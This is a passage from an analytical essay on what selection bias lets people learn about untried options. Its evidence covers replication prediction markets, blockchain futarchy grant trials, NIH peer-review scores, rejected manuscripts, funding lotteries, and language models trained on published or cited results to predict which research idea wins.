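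The 162 traders each received $50 worth of tokens and traded for two weeks in November 2021. They knew in advance that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest closing prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random from the remaining 17. Bets on the 15 studies that were not repeated would pay nothing.

A correct share in one of the 24 studies at the extremes paid 1 token, while a correct share in one of the two drawn by lot paid 8.5. Each of the middle studies had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, so a correct share in one paid

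(2/17) × 8.5 = 1 token

on average, the same as a share in the others. Without the draw, a trader who expected a study to finish in the middle would have had no reason to correct its price.

| Closing price | Studies | Repeated | Average forecast for those repeated | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 12 | 12 | 86.6% | 10 |
| Middle | 17 | 2 | about 63% | 0 |
| Lowest | 12 | 12 | 29.6% | 4 |

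(The forecast and result for the middle group follow by subtraction from the published totals.)

The average forecasts for the top and bottom groups were accurate. They implied 10.4 and 3.6 successes, and the repeats produced 10 and 4. Across all 26 studies, the correlation between price and outcome was 0.505, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.71. Holzmeister and colleagues call this "suggestive evidence" because it did not meet the strict threshold they had set beforehand. They had expected a correlation of about 0.67, based on earlier prediction markets. The market's Brier score was 0.188, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

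A simple survey did nearly as well as the market. Before trading began, the same people had given a probability for each study, without being paid for accuracy. The average of their answers had a correlation of 0.476 with the outcomes and a Brier score of 0.202. The difference between the survey's Brier score and the market's could easily be due to chance. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that polls may be a cheaper way to choose studies.

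A lab choosing a research direction would normally pursue only those at the top of the list. If the team had likewise repeated only the top-ranked findings, it would have seen 10 successes where traders forecast 10.4, and it would have had no evidence about how often low-priced findings replicate. It also repeated the bottom 12, and 4 of them replicated. Because the sample is small, the true rate for such findings could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%.

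Much less is known about the middle group. Both studies chosen at random failed to replicate, although their average forecast chance of replicating was about 63%. If the forecasts were right and the outcomes independent, two failures would occur about 14% of the time, so this result is weak evidence against the forecasts. It is compatible with any replication rate up to about 84%.

The replication rate for all 41 findings could be anywhere from 34% (14 findings), if all 15 studies that nobody repeated would have failed, to 71% (29 findings), if all 15 would have succeeded. Inverse-probability weighting, which counts each of the two results from the draw 8.5 times, gives an estimate of 34% because both failed. The estimate would have been 55% if one had succeeded and 76% if both had. Drawing two studies gave traders a reason to be honest about all 17, but two results are far too few to estimate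 how those 17 studies would have turned out.

The ranking also depended on what counted as success. At a reviewer's suggestion, the team tried a second criterion, under which a finding replicated if the new result was not statistically distinguishable from the original. By this test, 6 of the top 12 findings and 9 of the bottom 12 replicated, reversing the order of the two groups. An imprecise original result passes this test more easily because it is compatible with many later results. The traders were not at fault, since they had forecast a different criterion, but their prices would have misled a funder who cared about this one.

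The fixed public rule prevented the bias that arises when a chooser acts on private information. It is less clear whether anyone tried to steer the selection, because the team ran no comparison market on studies it had already committed to repeating. Replication is also easier to forecast than new research. Traders could read the original result and a detailed plan for each repeat, and the repeats had 3.5 times as many participants as the originals on average. A new research direction has no earlier result to consult, and a team may change its method several times before succeeding or giving up.

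### Coins and paired questions

Dynomight ran the trick-coin example from the futarchy dispute as a market with real traders. Everyone in such a market knows the true odds, so it can show whether traders factor the condition attached to a bet into the price they pay. Doing so would push the trick coin's price above its 59% chance of landing heads. The market can't measure how often a real lab knows something that traders don't, which determines how much this bias matters in practice.

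Forecasting sites such as Metaculus publish paired conditional questions that usually don't commit anyone to a decision. Forecasters therefore have little opportunity to influence decisions, but nobody can directly check the gap between the two forecasts in a pair against an outcome, such as the gap between 56% and 44% in the Alphabet example.

The accuracy record from such pairs is also lopsided. If a site runs 100 pairs about events that each have a 5% chance of happening, it will score about 95 forecasts that assume the event does not happen and about 5 that assume it does. A good average score would mostly reflect skill at predicting outcomes when the event does not happen. Pooling many pairs would help to check the gaps between paired forecasts only if the conditions came true for reasons unrelated to the outcomes.

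### Optimism's grants

In 2025, Optimism, the organization behind a group of linked blockchains called the Superchain, let traders choose five of 22 projects to receive grants of 100,000 OP each, paid in Optimism's own token. Traders forecast how much each project would add to the Superchain's total value locked (the value of the assets users deposit) over 84 days if it received a grant. The five projects with the highest average price over the last 24 hours won. Optimism's Grants Council, a committee, also chose from the same 22 projects.

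There was no second market on how much each project would grow without a grant. Prices therefore ranked the projects by expected growth, and a project that would have grown anyway could beat one that needed the money. Optimism could observe how the losing projects grew, but not how they would have grown with a grant from the contest. It promised to reward accurate forecasts and announced no separate treatment for bets on the losing projects.

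According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the traders' five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's top five. Two projects were on both lists, so the comparison depends on the other three from each. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the council ranked sixth, one point short of fifth place. The traders chose the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst. Rocket Pool, which the traders ranked first and the council second, stayed at zero throughout.

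The forecasts implied total growth of about $239 million for the traders' five projects, which was about $200 million too high by Optimism's count. All the markets opened at $50 million, and the top ten closed between $37 million and $59 million, so traders may have stayed near the starting figure. They also used play money, so they had little incentive to be accurate. Such forecasts can still be useful for choosing projects if the errors affect every project equally, but this trial was too small to show whether they did.

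Some participants could steer the result. On Optimism's forum, one group of participants warned that teams could easily coordinate votes for their own projects. A trader who had started with only 100 play tokens hesitated to sell because the sale would have changed the top five.

Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* tests whether the grants caused any of the growth by comparing projects just above and just below the cutoff, on the assumption that they are otherwise similar. Polynomial in fifth place and Silo in sixth had almost identical prices, but only Polynomial won a grant from the traders. Projects with grants appeared to grow more at first, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once Optimism accounted for their earlier growth.

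The comparison has a more basic problem. Optimism's list of awards shows that the Grants Council gave the same sum to Silo and to four other projects that the traders did not fund. The two projects closest to the cutoff therefore both had grants, which makes it hard to learn from them what a grant does.

The council may also have been a poor benchmark. One participant in its vote complained that the council had received little more than a list of names, and admitted leaving some places blank on their ballot. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process. The participant suggested comparing the traders' choices with projects drawn at random. This would test whether the traders could beat chance and show what happens when grants go to projects that neither the traders nor the council favored.

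### Pricing both branches with real money

A trial by the Uniswap Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, fixed two of these weaknesses. Geer (2025) reports that the foundation opened two markets for each of four lending services in July 2025. One market predicted the value of the service's deposits on Uniswap's blockchain, Unichain, if the service received $100,000, and the other predicted the value if it did not. The service with the largest difference between the two predictions would win the money. Over five days, 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000.

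Morpho won the grant and later had average deposits of $207 million over 30 days, 11.8% more than forecast. That result tests the forecast for Morpho with a grant. It is much weaker evidence of whether the foundation chose well, because the choice depended on the differences between forecasts with and without a grant.

The trial produced eight conditional forecasts, and half of the conditions came true. Morpho received the grant, and the other three services did not. Nobody can observe Morpho's deposits without the grant or the other services' deposits with it. The winner was chosen by the difference between each service's forecasts with and without the grant, so one of the two forecasts behind each difference can't be checked. If traders had overestimated Morpho's deposits with and without the grant by the same amount, the foundation would still have made the right choice, but the forecast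 with the grant would have looked wrong. If they had been right about deposits with the grant and much too low about deposits without it, that forecast would have looked excellent even though the grant achieved almost nothing.

Geer calls the trial a proof of concept and lists complexity and insider bias among the problems to solve. Repeating the trial with the same rule would add scored forecasts only for winners with grants and losers without them. To learn about winners without grants and losers with them, the foundation would sometimes have to fund a service that did not have the largest difference.

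### MetaDAO and proposals designed to pass

MetaDAO, an organization on the Solana blockchain, regularly uses conditional markets to make governance decisions. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* explains the process using the example of a proposal to cut token rewards by 70%. Traders deposit money and receive one set of tokens for the case where the proposal passes and another for the case where it fails. They then trade the organization's token in a separate market for each case. The proposal passes if the average price over the trading period is higher in the "pass" market by a set margin, such as 3%. Trades in the losing market are cancelled.

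These trades have no later outcome to score them against, so even a long record of decisions doesn't yield anything like a Brier score. If the proposal passes, a trader who bought in the "pass" market owns the organization's token, which has no final value on a fixed date. Its price may rise or fall later for many reasons, and nobody sees what it would have been worth if the proposal had failed.

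The prices do not fully determine which proposals are carried out either. According to Blockworks, any three of six keyholders can remove or cancel proposals when normal execution is not possible. Traders who expect the keyholders to use this power would have to account for it when they trade.

MetaDAO's founder cites one failed attempt as evidence that its markets resist manipulation. In the account in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, a proposer wanted to buy $50,000 worth of tokens below the market price and spent $250,000 trying to push the proposal through. Other traders bet against him, and it failed. But when a proposal fails, trades in the "pass" market are void, so the proposer may have recovered much of that money. One failure is also weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed, because a successful one could look like an ordinary approval.

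*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) argues that a proposer can often exploit the comparison between the two prices. The proposer may gain a great deal from approval, while the loss is spread over all token holders. The proposer can therefore have reason to spend money supporting the "pass" price, and a failed attempt costs little because the trades are void. Skeptics may not sell enough to stop this, especially if the proposal is vague and they fear that the proposer knows something good about it.

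Other methods change what the prices measure. A proposer can leave an important detail unsettled until trading has started. This deliberately recreates the private-pilot problem, because the proposal then tends to pass only if the news about that detail is good. A proposer can also threaten to harm the organization if the proposal fails, which makes passing it look better by comparison. A research team whose cooperation a lab needs could similarly threaten to leave unless the lab chooses its direction.

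The analysis uses hypothetical examples, which show that such strategies are possible but not how common they are. One reader doubted that the strategies matter much in practice. He argued that if an organization approved a proposal that took 1% or 2% of its value, traders would expect more such losses and might mark down the "pass" price by 5% or 10%, which would make the proposal much harder to push through. The reply was that approving one bad proposal doesn't change the rule for the next, so it need not lead to others. Neither side offered trading data to settle the question.

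The proposed defenses include enforceable promises, markets that let outsiders bet against a proposal, and a lottery like Dynomight's, in which bets stand only when the decision is made at random. A further recommendation is that human reviewers reject vague or threatening proposals before trading begins. An acknowledged risk is that these reviewers could favor their own proposals and block rival ones. They would also leave more options untested, since the proposals they reject would be neither priced nor tried.

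## Evidence from funded and rejected research proposals

Research funders have chosen among proposals for decades, and many keep their reviewers' scores. A score is in effect a conditional forecast of how good the research will be if the funder pays for it.

Most of these forecasts never resolve. At the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, committees of scientists review applications for the R01, its main research grant. For most of the period from 1980 to 2008, they rejected 40% to 50% of applications without a full discussion. They scored the rest, and NIH converted the scores to percentiles, where 0 was the best. Each NIH institute then generally funded applications in order of score until its money ran out. In 2013, only 14% of applications received funding.

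A rejected applicant may drop the idea, revise it and apply again, or pursue it with other funding. If the project goes ahead on a smaller budget, its result doesn't settle a forecast about what it would have achieved with the grant.

The scores are also not probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Researchers instead check whether proposals with better scores lead to more papers and citations. Both counts are crude measures of success, because a sound project can produce a useful negative result that few people cite.

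### Scores among funded grants

The largest study of this kind is by Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), who linked 137,215 R01 grants to the papers that acknowledged them. They compared grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. Grants with scores about 10 points worse had 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. The reviewers therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' records.

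Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed 102,740 of these grants, all with scores of 20 or better. They chose this range because NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Within this range, scores accounted for less than 1% of the variation in output, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.09. If NIH had funded only half of these grants, chosen by score, a grant in the top half by citations would have had a 58% chance of selection, compared with 50% under random selection. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

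Part of the difference between the two studies comes from range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when a sample covers only a narrow range of scores. Suppose a funder's scores are spread evenly from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), and average output falls steadily from 20 papers at the best score to 10 at the worst. Luck typically moves each project's output up or down by 5 papers. If the funder carried out every proposal, the correlation between score and output would be −0.5.

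Now suppose the funder supports only proposals with scores from 0 to 20. Average output falls from 20 papers to 18 across this range, while luck still moves each project's output by 5 papers. The correlation between score and output shrinks to −0.11, although the reviewers are as good as before.

On the same assumptions, the correlation of −0.09 among high-scoring NIH grants would correspond to about −0.4 across all proposals. But this estimate depends on those assumptions, because average output might fall steeply or stop falling among proposals below the funding line, and we can't tell which from the results of high-scoring grants.

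A weak correlation can also hide a difference that matters to a large funder. Fang and colleagues found that each additional point went with 9.6 fewer citations on average, so a grant with a score of 15 would have about 96 fewer than one with a score of 5. The average R01 in Li and Agha's data had 291 citations, but the number varied enormously. Scores are therefore a poor guide to which of two good proposals will do better, yet they could still help an agency that funds thousands. (Some of the 96 may reflect changes over time, because newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations.)

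The NIH record also contains a small example of funding decisions based on information outside the scores. About 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50, and among these, grants with worse scores tended to receive more citations. Li and Agha attribute this to program officers, who made rare exceptions for applications they had other reasons to favor and often chose well. Someone who learned only from the funded grants could wrongly conclude that a score of 80 is more promising than a score of 50, much as the learner in the earlier example overrated unconventional proposals.

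Li and Agha argue that such selection is too rare to affect their main result much, and that it would make the scores look less predictive than they are. However, Fang and colleagues cite a government report which found that exceptions to the usual cutoff made up 13% of the R01 applications funded in fiscal years 2003 to 2007. Li and Agha's result could therefore understate how predictive the scores are by more than they supposed.

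Studies of funded grants can test forecasts about the projects that the funder chose. They provide almost no evidence about rejected proposals, apart from the few that an official funded anyway. Li and Agha acknowledge that they can't directly assess whether NIH rejects promising work. They think this is unlikely because funded grants with better scores had better results, but that inference assumes the pattern also holds for rejected proposals, for which they have no results.

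### Near misses and narrow wins

Some researchers compare applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff, as Optimism did with its grants. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It resembles a lottery if applicants near the cutoff land on one side or the other largely by luck.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, compared 561 narrow winners with 623 near misses among junior scientists who sought R01 grants between 1990 and 2005. The groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures taken before the decision, including past publications and citations. They also used each applicant's position above or below the funding line to estimate the effect of funding, because officials sometimes depart from the line for reasons that could also affect later success.

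Rejection raised the near misses' chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points. The near misses who stayed published about as many papers as the narrow winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. Wang and colleagues concluded that an early setback appears to improve the work of those who persevere.

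This result concerns scientists, not the ideas they proposed. Wang and colleagues counted all of a scientist's papers, whether or not they came from the rejected proposal. A scientist who narrowly missed funding, abandoned the proposal and did well with another idea counts the same as one who carried out the original plan.

Many near misses also soon got funding. An R01 was worth $1.3 million on average over five years, but near misses who stayed in the system received only $0.29 million less from NIH over that time than narrow winners. Some may have won a grant for a revised version of the same proposal, and others for something new.

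The more near misses leave, the harder it is to interpret the success of those who remain. Suppose there are 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses, and rejection has no effect on anyone's work. In each group, half are strong researchers, with 20% of their papers becoming hits, and half are weaker, with 10%. Of the narrow winners, 20 strong and 20 weaker researchers apply for another grant. Of the near misses, 30 strong researchers and no weaker ones do. If everyone publishes the same number of papers, the hit rate among those who apply again is 15% for narrow winners and 20% for near misses.

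Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this by removing the least successful narrow winners until the same share remained in each group. In the example, removing ten weaker narrow winners raises the winners' hit rate to only 16.7%, which leaves a gap that rejection did not cause.

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) studied 109,624 applications to 14 programs run by six funders. Among 1,699 applicants close to a funding line, those who were rejected and later applied again had more citations between applications than winners who applied again. But when they counted everyone, including people who never returned, they found no clear difference in citations after the first decision. They concluded that unfunded researchers are probably more likely to apply again if their work has gone well. Wang and colleagues, however, report that their result held when they followed everyone who continued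 to publish. The advantage of near misses is therefore uncertain, even for the scientists these studies can observe.

The same design could provide evidence about rejected ideas. If luck decides which proposals fall just above the line and which fall just below, the two groups are similar on average, and the narrow winners' results show roughly how the near misses' projects would have done with a grant. A researcher would have to record the result of each funded project instead of counting everything its leader published. Even then, the estimate would apply only to proposals that almost won.

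Some studies include proposals further from the funding line and adjust for differences between winners and losers. Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, in *The effect of public funding on research output*, followed the teams behind 1,263 proposals to New Zealand's Marsden Fund and used the reviewers' evaluations to correct for selection. Te Pūnaha Matatini, a New Zealand research center, reports that grants in this study led to more papers and citations. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a 2026 study of applicants in the United Kingdom, found no significant effect on papers or citations, though winners later received much more research income.

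These adjustments depend on the records containing everything relevant to the funding decision. They also estimate how a grant changes a researcher's output, not how well the rejected project would have worked. The estimated effect could be equally small for a strong proposal and a weak one if both applicants would have published just as much on other topics without the grant.

### Rejected papers that other journals published

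When a journal rejects a paper, the research already exists and the authors can send it elsewhere. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals rejected 946 of them, and other journals later published 757 (80%) of those.

Manuscripts that editors rejected without review generally received fewer citations later than those rejected after review, as did papers with lower reviewer scores compared with higher-scoring ones. But the journals had rejected all of the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without review.

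The 14 rejections are weaker evidence of poor judgment than they seem. The journals accepted only 62 of the 819 papers that were eventually published. If they had chosen 62 at random, they would have accepted one of the 14 on average, and would have missed all 14 about one time in three. The result gives no sign that editors could recognize the most influential papers, but it doesn't show that the editors did worse than chance.

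Another problem with citation counts is that publication in a leading journal attracts readers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reduces this problem by comparing each rejected paper with others in the journal that eventually published it. On average, the rejected papers received 40% as many citations as that journal's median paper. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports a similar pattern for a journal of social simulation. The journal's own articles averaged 34.4 citations, while papers it had rejected that were published in other journals averaged 13.7.

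The comparisons still leave out papers that were never published. Siler and colleagues found no published version of 189 of the rejected manuscripts. In *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal*, 243 of 331 rejected articles later appeared in other journals. Articles that had gone to reviewers were 1.5 times as likely to be published elsewhere as those that editors had rejected immediately. If the missing papers were weaker on average, comparing only published ones makes the editors seem less discerning than they were.

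Unpublished papers are easier to study in economics because economists often post drafts before publication, and other researchers can cite a draft even if no journal accepts it. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes how Card and DellaVigna used these citations to study submissions to leading economics journals. Even among rejected papers, those with better reviews received more citations.

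Researchers can track outcomes for most of the papers a journal rejected, including many that its editors thought poor, but not for research that nobody carried out. The reviewers also had an easier task than funders do, because they could read the results before judging the work.

### Funding by lottery

A funder can create the missing comparison by choosing some projects at random. In a partial lottery, reviewers first remove proposals they consider unsuitable, and the funder then picks from the rest by random draw. Fang and colleagues proposed such a draw among the best-scoring fifth of NIH applications.

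The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a partial lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013. According to *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, this was the first scheme to distribute government research money at random. The grants are relatively small and support risky projects that might transform a field. In a survey of applicants, 25% considered a lottery inappropriate for these grants, and support was lower for using one for other types of grant. Barnett (2016) suggested in *Funding by Lottery* that few funders had followed New Zealand because staff and politicians find the idea unpalatable.

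Casadevall and Fang (2016), two advocates of lotteries, wrote in *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”* that they strongly suspected the New Zealand scheme would show that missing out on a grant reduces a researcher's output. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, later compared winners and losers among 88 researchers, following them for an average of 3.8 years.

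| Outcome | Winners' rate divided by losers' rate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

The trial neither confirms nor refutes the prediction, because its interval for the effect of a grant runs from a one-third reduction in publications to an increase of nearly 40%. Other things being equal, narrowing that interval to about 10% either way would take roughly 15 times as many researchers, or about 1,300.

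Like the near-miss studies, this trial followed researchers rather than their proposed projects, so it doesn't show whether the losers carried out their ideas with other money or whether those ideas worked. HERC, a health economics center at the University of Oxford whose researchers took part in the trial, plans to study the question further with the British Academy. The academy uses a lottery in its small grants program and reports a more diverse group of winners in the first year, but this doesn't show which projects work.

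A funder that chooses winners by lottery could learn about the losing projects without following them, because the winners are a random sample of the shortlist. It could also test its reviewers by comparing their scores from before the draw with the winners' results.

Even with a lottery, the funder learns only about shortlisted proposals. Suppose it scores 1,000 proposals, puts the best 200 in the draw and funds 100 of them. The results are good evidence about the 100 losers, but no evidence about the 800 proposals that never entered. In the earlier example, where scores have a correlation of −0.5 with output across all proposals, the expected correlation among the 100 winners is only −0.11. With so few projects, the margin of error is about 0.2 either way, so the funder could easily conclude that its reviewers had no skill.

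The funder would have to let some of the other 800 proposals into the draw to find out how well its reviewers had judged them, but those are the proposals the reviewers most want to keep out.

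## Models trained on published results to predict which method wins

Published papers contain far more research results than any funder's files, and developers have begun to train language models on them. In the usual task, a model reads short descriptions of two ideas and predicts which will perform better. The correct answers come from existing experiments, so developers can collect thousands of examples without paying for new projects, but the examples only include ideas that led to a published result.

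### From an idea to a training label

An idea yields a training label only if someone chooses it, carries it out and reports the result. Researchers pass over most ideas without knowing how they would have turned out, just as funders do when they reject proposals. A team with poor early results may also stop before it has a number to publish, so even the completed projects are a favorable sample.

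Selective reporting is harder to correct for because whether a result is published depends on the result. Suppose researchers test 100 new optimizers and 100 new architectures, and 50 of the optimizers and 20 of the architectures beat the standard method. If the researchers publish every success and one failure in ten, the published success rate is 91% for optimizers (50 of 55) and 71% for architectures (20 of 28).

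In general, if researchers publish a share s of their successes and a share f of their failures, then

published odds = true odds × s/f,

where the odds are the number of successes for each failure. In the example, s/f is 10, so the odds rise from 1 to 10 for optimizers and from 0.25 to 2.5 for architectures. Both look much better than they are, but the ranking is still right. It can flip if researchers report failures more often in one area than in the other. If benchmark studies retest optimizers so often that half of the failures appear in print, the optimizers' published success rate is 67%, below the architectures' 71%.

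Inverse-probability weighting does not solve this problem. It requires the chance that an idea with given features enters the record, but two ideas with identical features have different chances if only one of them worked. The correction requires f, which a learner can't estimate from a record that omits the failures.

Comparing two published methods avoids some of the distortion, since both have a score and the label depends only on which is higher. How much it avoids depends on where the pairs come from.

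### Pairs from the same paper

In 2025, developers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict which of two ideas from the same conference paper performed better, and added a program that looks up related papers. A pair could be two methods for jailbreaking a language model (getting it to ignore its safety training). If the paper tested both ideas on several benchmarks, the one that won on most of them counted as the winner. The developers collected 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 human-checked pairs for testing. The test pairs came from papers published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the results.

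The system picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. Leading models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance, even with the same search program. The developers also compared the system with 25 experts on 45 pairs from natural language processing. The system was right 64.4% of the time and the experts 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. If the system's mistakes were unrelated to the experts', a gap at least that large would occur about one time in seven even if both were equally accurate.

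A larger worry is that a published method has usually beaten its baselines, the older methods it is compared with, because a method that loses to them is hard to publish. A model could therefore do well by learning to spot which idea is the paper's own. Suppose each paper compares its new method with two baselines, and the new method wins 90% of these comparisons. Two of the three possible pairs include the new method. A model that always picks the new method, and guesses between the two baselines, would be right in

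(2/3) × 0.9 + (1/3) × 0.5 = 77%

of cases without knowing anything about why methods work. The match with the system's actual score is a coincidence, but it shows that a score of 77% can't rule out the shortcut.

The developers looked for shortcuts of this kind and concluded that the system is robust to the human bias toward recent ideas. Their conclusion is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, since a paper's own method is usually the newest one in it.

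They also had a language model examine small samples of the system's choices and propose 500 ways in which the ideas it preferred might differ from the others, such as being more mathematical. They kept the 289 features that the winning idea had in a quarter to three quarters of the test pairs. For each feature, they compared the system's accuracy when the winner had the feature with its accuracy when the winner lacked it. A system that relied entirely on one feature would score 100% and 0%. This system averaged 81.3% and 68.5%. For 34 features, including greater complexity and a narrower focus, its accuracy was below 62% when the winner lacked the feature. It passed the tests for bias toward new architectures, heavy mathematics or entirely novel ideas.

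These results make it unlikely that the system follows a single crude rule. It could still combine many weak cues, and the developers say they can't rule out that it relies on spurious features. The tests also can't show how the system would treat an idea that didn't get published, because every test pair came from a published paper.

To address this gap, the developers ran a smaller test on 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, half from an AI system and half from NLP researchers. Experts had carried out the ideas for another study, spending an average of 103.4 hours on each. The developers paired each idea with its baseline and dropped the ties, which left 33 pairs. The system correctly predicted the winner in 21 of them, or 63.6%.

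The 95% confidence interval for 21 out of 33 runs from about 47% to 78%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Someone flipping a coin would get at least 21 right about one time in twelve. A test would need a little over 100 pairs to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 63.6% from guessing. At the same number of hours per idea, that would take more than 10,000 hours.

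Besides a coin flip, the system can be compared with a rule that always picks the baseline. Every pair set a new idea against an existing baseline, so this rule would be right whenever the new idea lost. If 21 of the 33 new ideas had lost, the rule would have done as well as the system. Although this test is small, it is more relevant to untried directions than the 1,585 published pairs are, because an idea did not have to succeed to be included.

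### Pairs from leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* uses data from leaderboards, public tables that rank methods by benchmark score. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan collected NLP leaderboards from PapersWithCode and traced the entries to the papers that introduced each method. A language model then described each idea without its name, date or results. The two ideas in a pair can come from different papers, each of which may have reported a success. This makes picking a paper's own method a less reliable shortcut, but the data still include only ideas with reported scores.

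The 11,488 pairs also leave out ideas that scored similarly. Mule and colleagues measured the gap between two ideas in standard deviations of the scores on that leaderboard, and kept pairs with gaps of roughly one, two or three, with a minimum of 0.8. A lab choosing between two promising methods may well face a smaller gap.

An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the winner regardless of which idea came first. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with supervised fine-tuning to name the winner directly scored highest, at 77.1%. A version trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering scored 71.35%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 61.1% without extra training.

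The abstract gives a score of 30% for untrained models of this size, while the introduction gives 20.13%. These figures seem to come from two different models, since the detailed results list 30.03% for Llama 3.1 and 20.14% for Qwen3. A model that guesses at random each time has a one-in-four chance of being right in both orders. A model that favors whichever idea comes first can score lower, because this bias makes it wrong in one of the two orders.

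The 25% baseline can also make a weak result look strong. A rule such as "pick the longer description" gives the same answer in both orders, so it would score about 50% even if length had nothing to do with success. This matters for a test that Mule and colleagues ran on 705 pairs from outside NLP, in areas such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction. The best trained model scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. On the main test, the trained models gave the same answer in both orders for more than 85% of pairs. If the best model did so for 85% of the new pairs, about 58% of its consistent answers were right. If it did so for 95%, about 52% were right, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

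The models did better on 1,750 pairs from the developers of the GPT-4.1 system, where the best one scored 67.5%. Mule and colleagues compare this with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 and its search program, but that version was not fine-tuned. The fine-tuned system scored 77% on a test set of a different size, so that score is not directly comparable with the 67.5%.

The models learned, in part, to favor recent ideas. On the pairs with the largest gaps, all but one of the trained models were strongly biased toward the newer idea. One model's justifications often called an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. The same model scored best on both transfer tests, so part of what transferred may be an ability to tell which idea is newer.

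Mule and colleagues suggest that the bias toward newer ideas reflects uneven data and the tendency of recent ideas to be stronger. Favoring the newer idea makes sense when predicting leaderboard results, because researchers usually publish methods that improve on earlier ones. It doesn't help a lab choose between two equally new ideas.

Another weakness of leaderboard labels is that each score measures the whole system a team entered, including its tuning and model size. Careful tuning can matter more than the idea, as the disputes over AdamW show, so a model trained on these scores may attribute the results of a team's effort to its idea.

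### Citations as labels

Citations can provide more training data than benchmark results. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and labeled the paper with significantly more citations as the better one. They trained models to pick the better paper from the titles and abstracts. Each pair was shown in both orders, and their best model, with 30 billion parameters, was right both times for 82.7% of the test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training.

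Abstracts usually include the main result, so this model is forecasting how other researchers will respond to a finished experiment, not how the experiment will turn out. In one published example, it correctly picked a paper about an optimization algorithm over one about synthetic training data. Its stated reason was that optimization algorithms stay relevant for longer, while methods for producing synthetic data change quickly. That argument is about the topic, so it would apply equally to an algorithm that did not work.

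The model also predicted other forms of approval. It identified the paper with higher review scores at a machine learning conference in 88.5% of pairs, and the paper with more online attention in 86.3%. Tong and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a general scientific taste, but a narrower skill at predicting what people will notice would explain it just as well. Fame and topic are less likely to be full explanations, because training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when the two papers were linked to the same faculty member or covered closely matched topics. These controls don't show whether the more cited paper's method worked better.

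Citation counts give some information about what works, because researchers build on useful methods, but they also depend on how many people work on the problem. A method that succeeds on a problem with 1,000 researchers will probably collect more citations than an equally successful method for a problem with 20.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of their judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. A panel of three leading language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the ideas experimentally. Although the ideas were new, the judge used to train the model was itself trained only on research that people had chosen to do, finished and written up.

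### Journal tiers as labels

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the author's connections. They instead labeled each paper by the tier of its journal. Experts sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, and models learned to predict a paper's tier from a short pitch containing only its research question and theory. The best accuracy in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing.

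The pitches omitted all methods and results, so the models had no direct evidence of whether a study had worked. They learned which questions and framings tend to appear in leading journals. Gong and colleagues describe the tier as a proxy for how a field judges research, not as a measure of its true quality.

In management research, the best model assigned 59.2% of 120 pitches to the right journal tier. A majority vote among 48 journal editors and editorial board members was right for 41.6% of the 89 pitches on which the vote was not tied. The model had trained on 4,479 labeled pitches, while each editor rated eight from experience. In this comparison, the model was better at matching pitches to journals, but an editor who gave a poor idea a low rating would be marked wrong if a top journal had published it.

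Some of the models' accuracy may come from recognizing how authors write. When Gong and colleagues replaced the pitches with much shorter statements of the idea, a small model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. A larger model's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it seems to have relied less on the wording.

Editorial standards also change over time. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on papers published after June 2025, compared with 58.3% for the same type of model trained on recent papers. The older training data led it to rate about 50% too many papers as exceptional.

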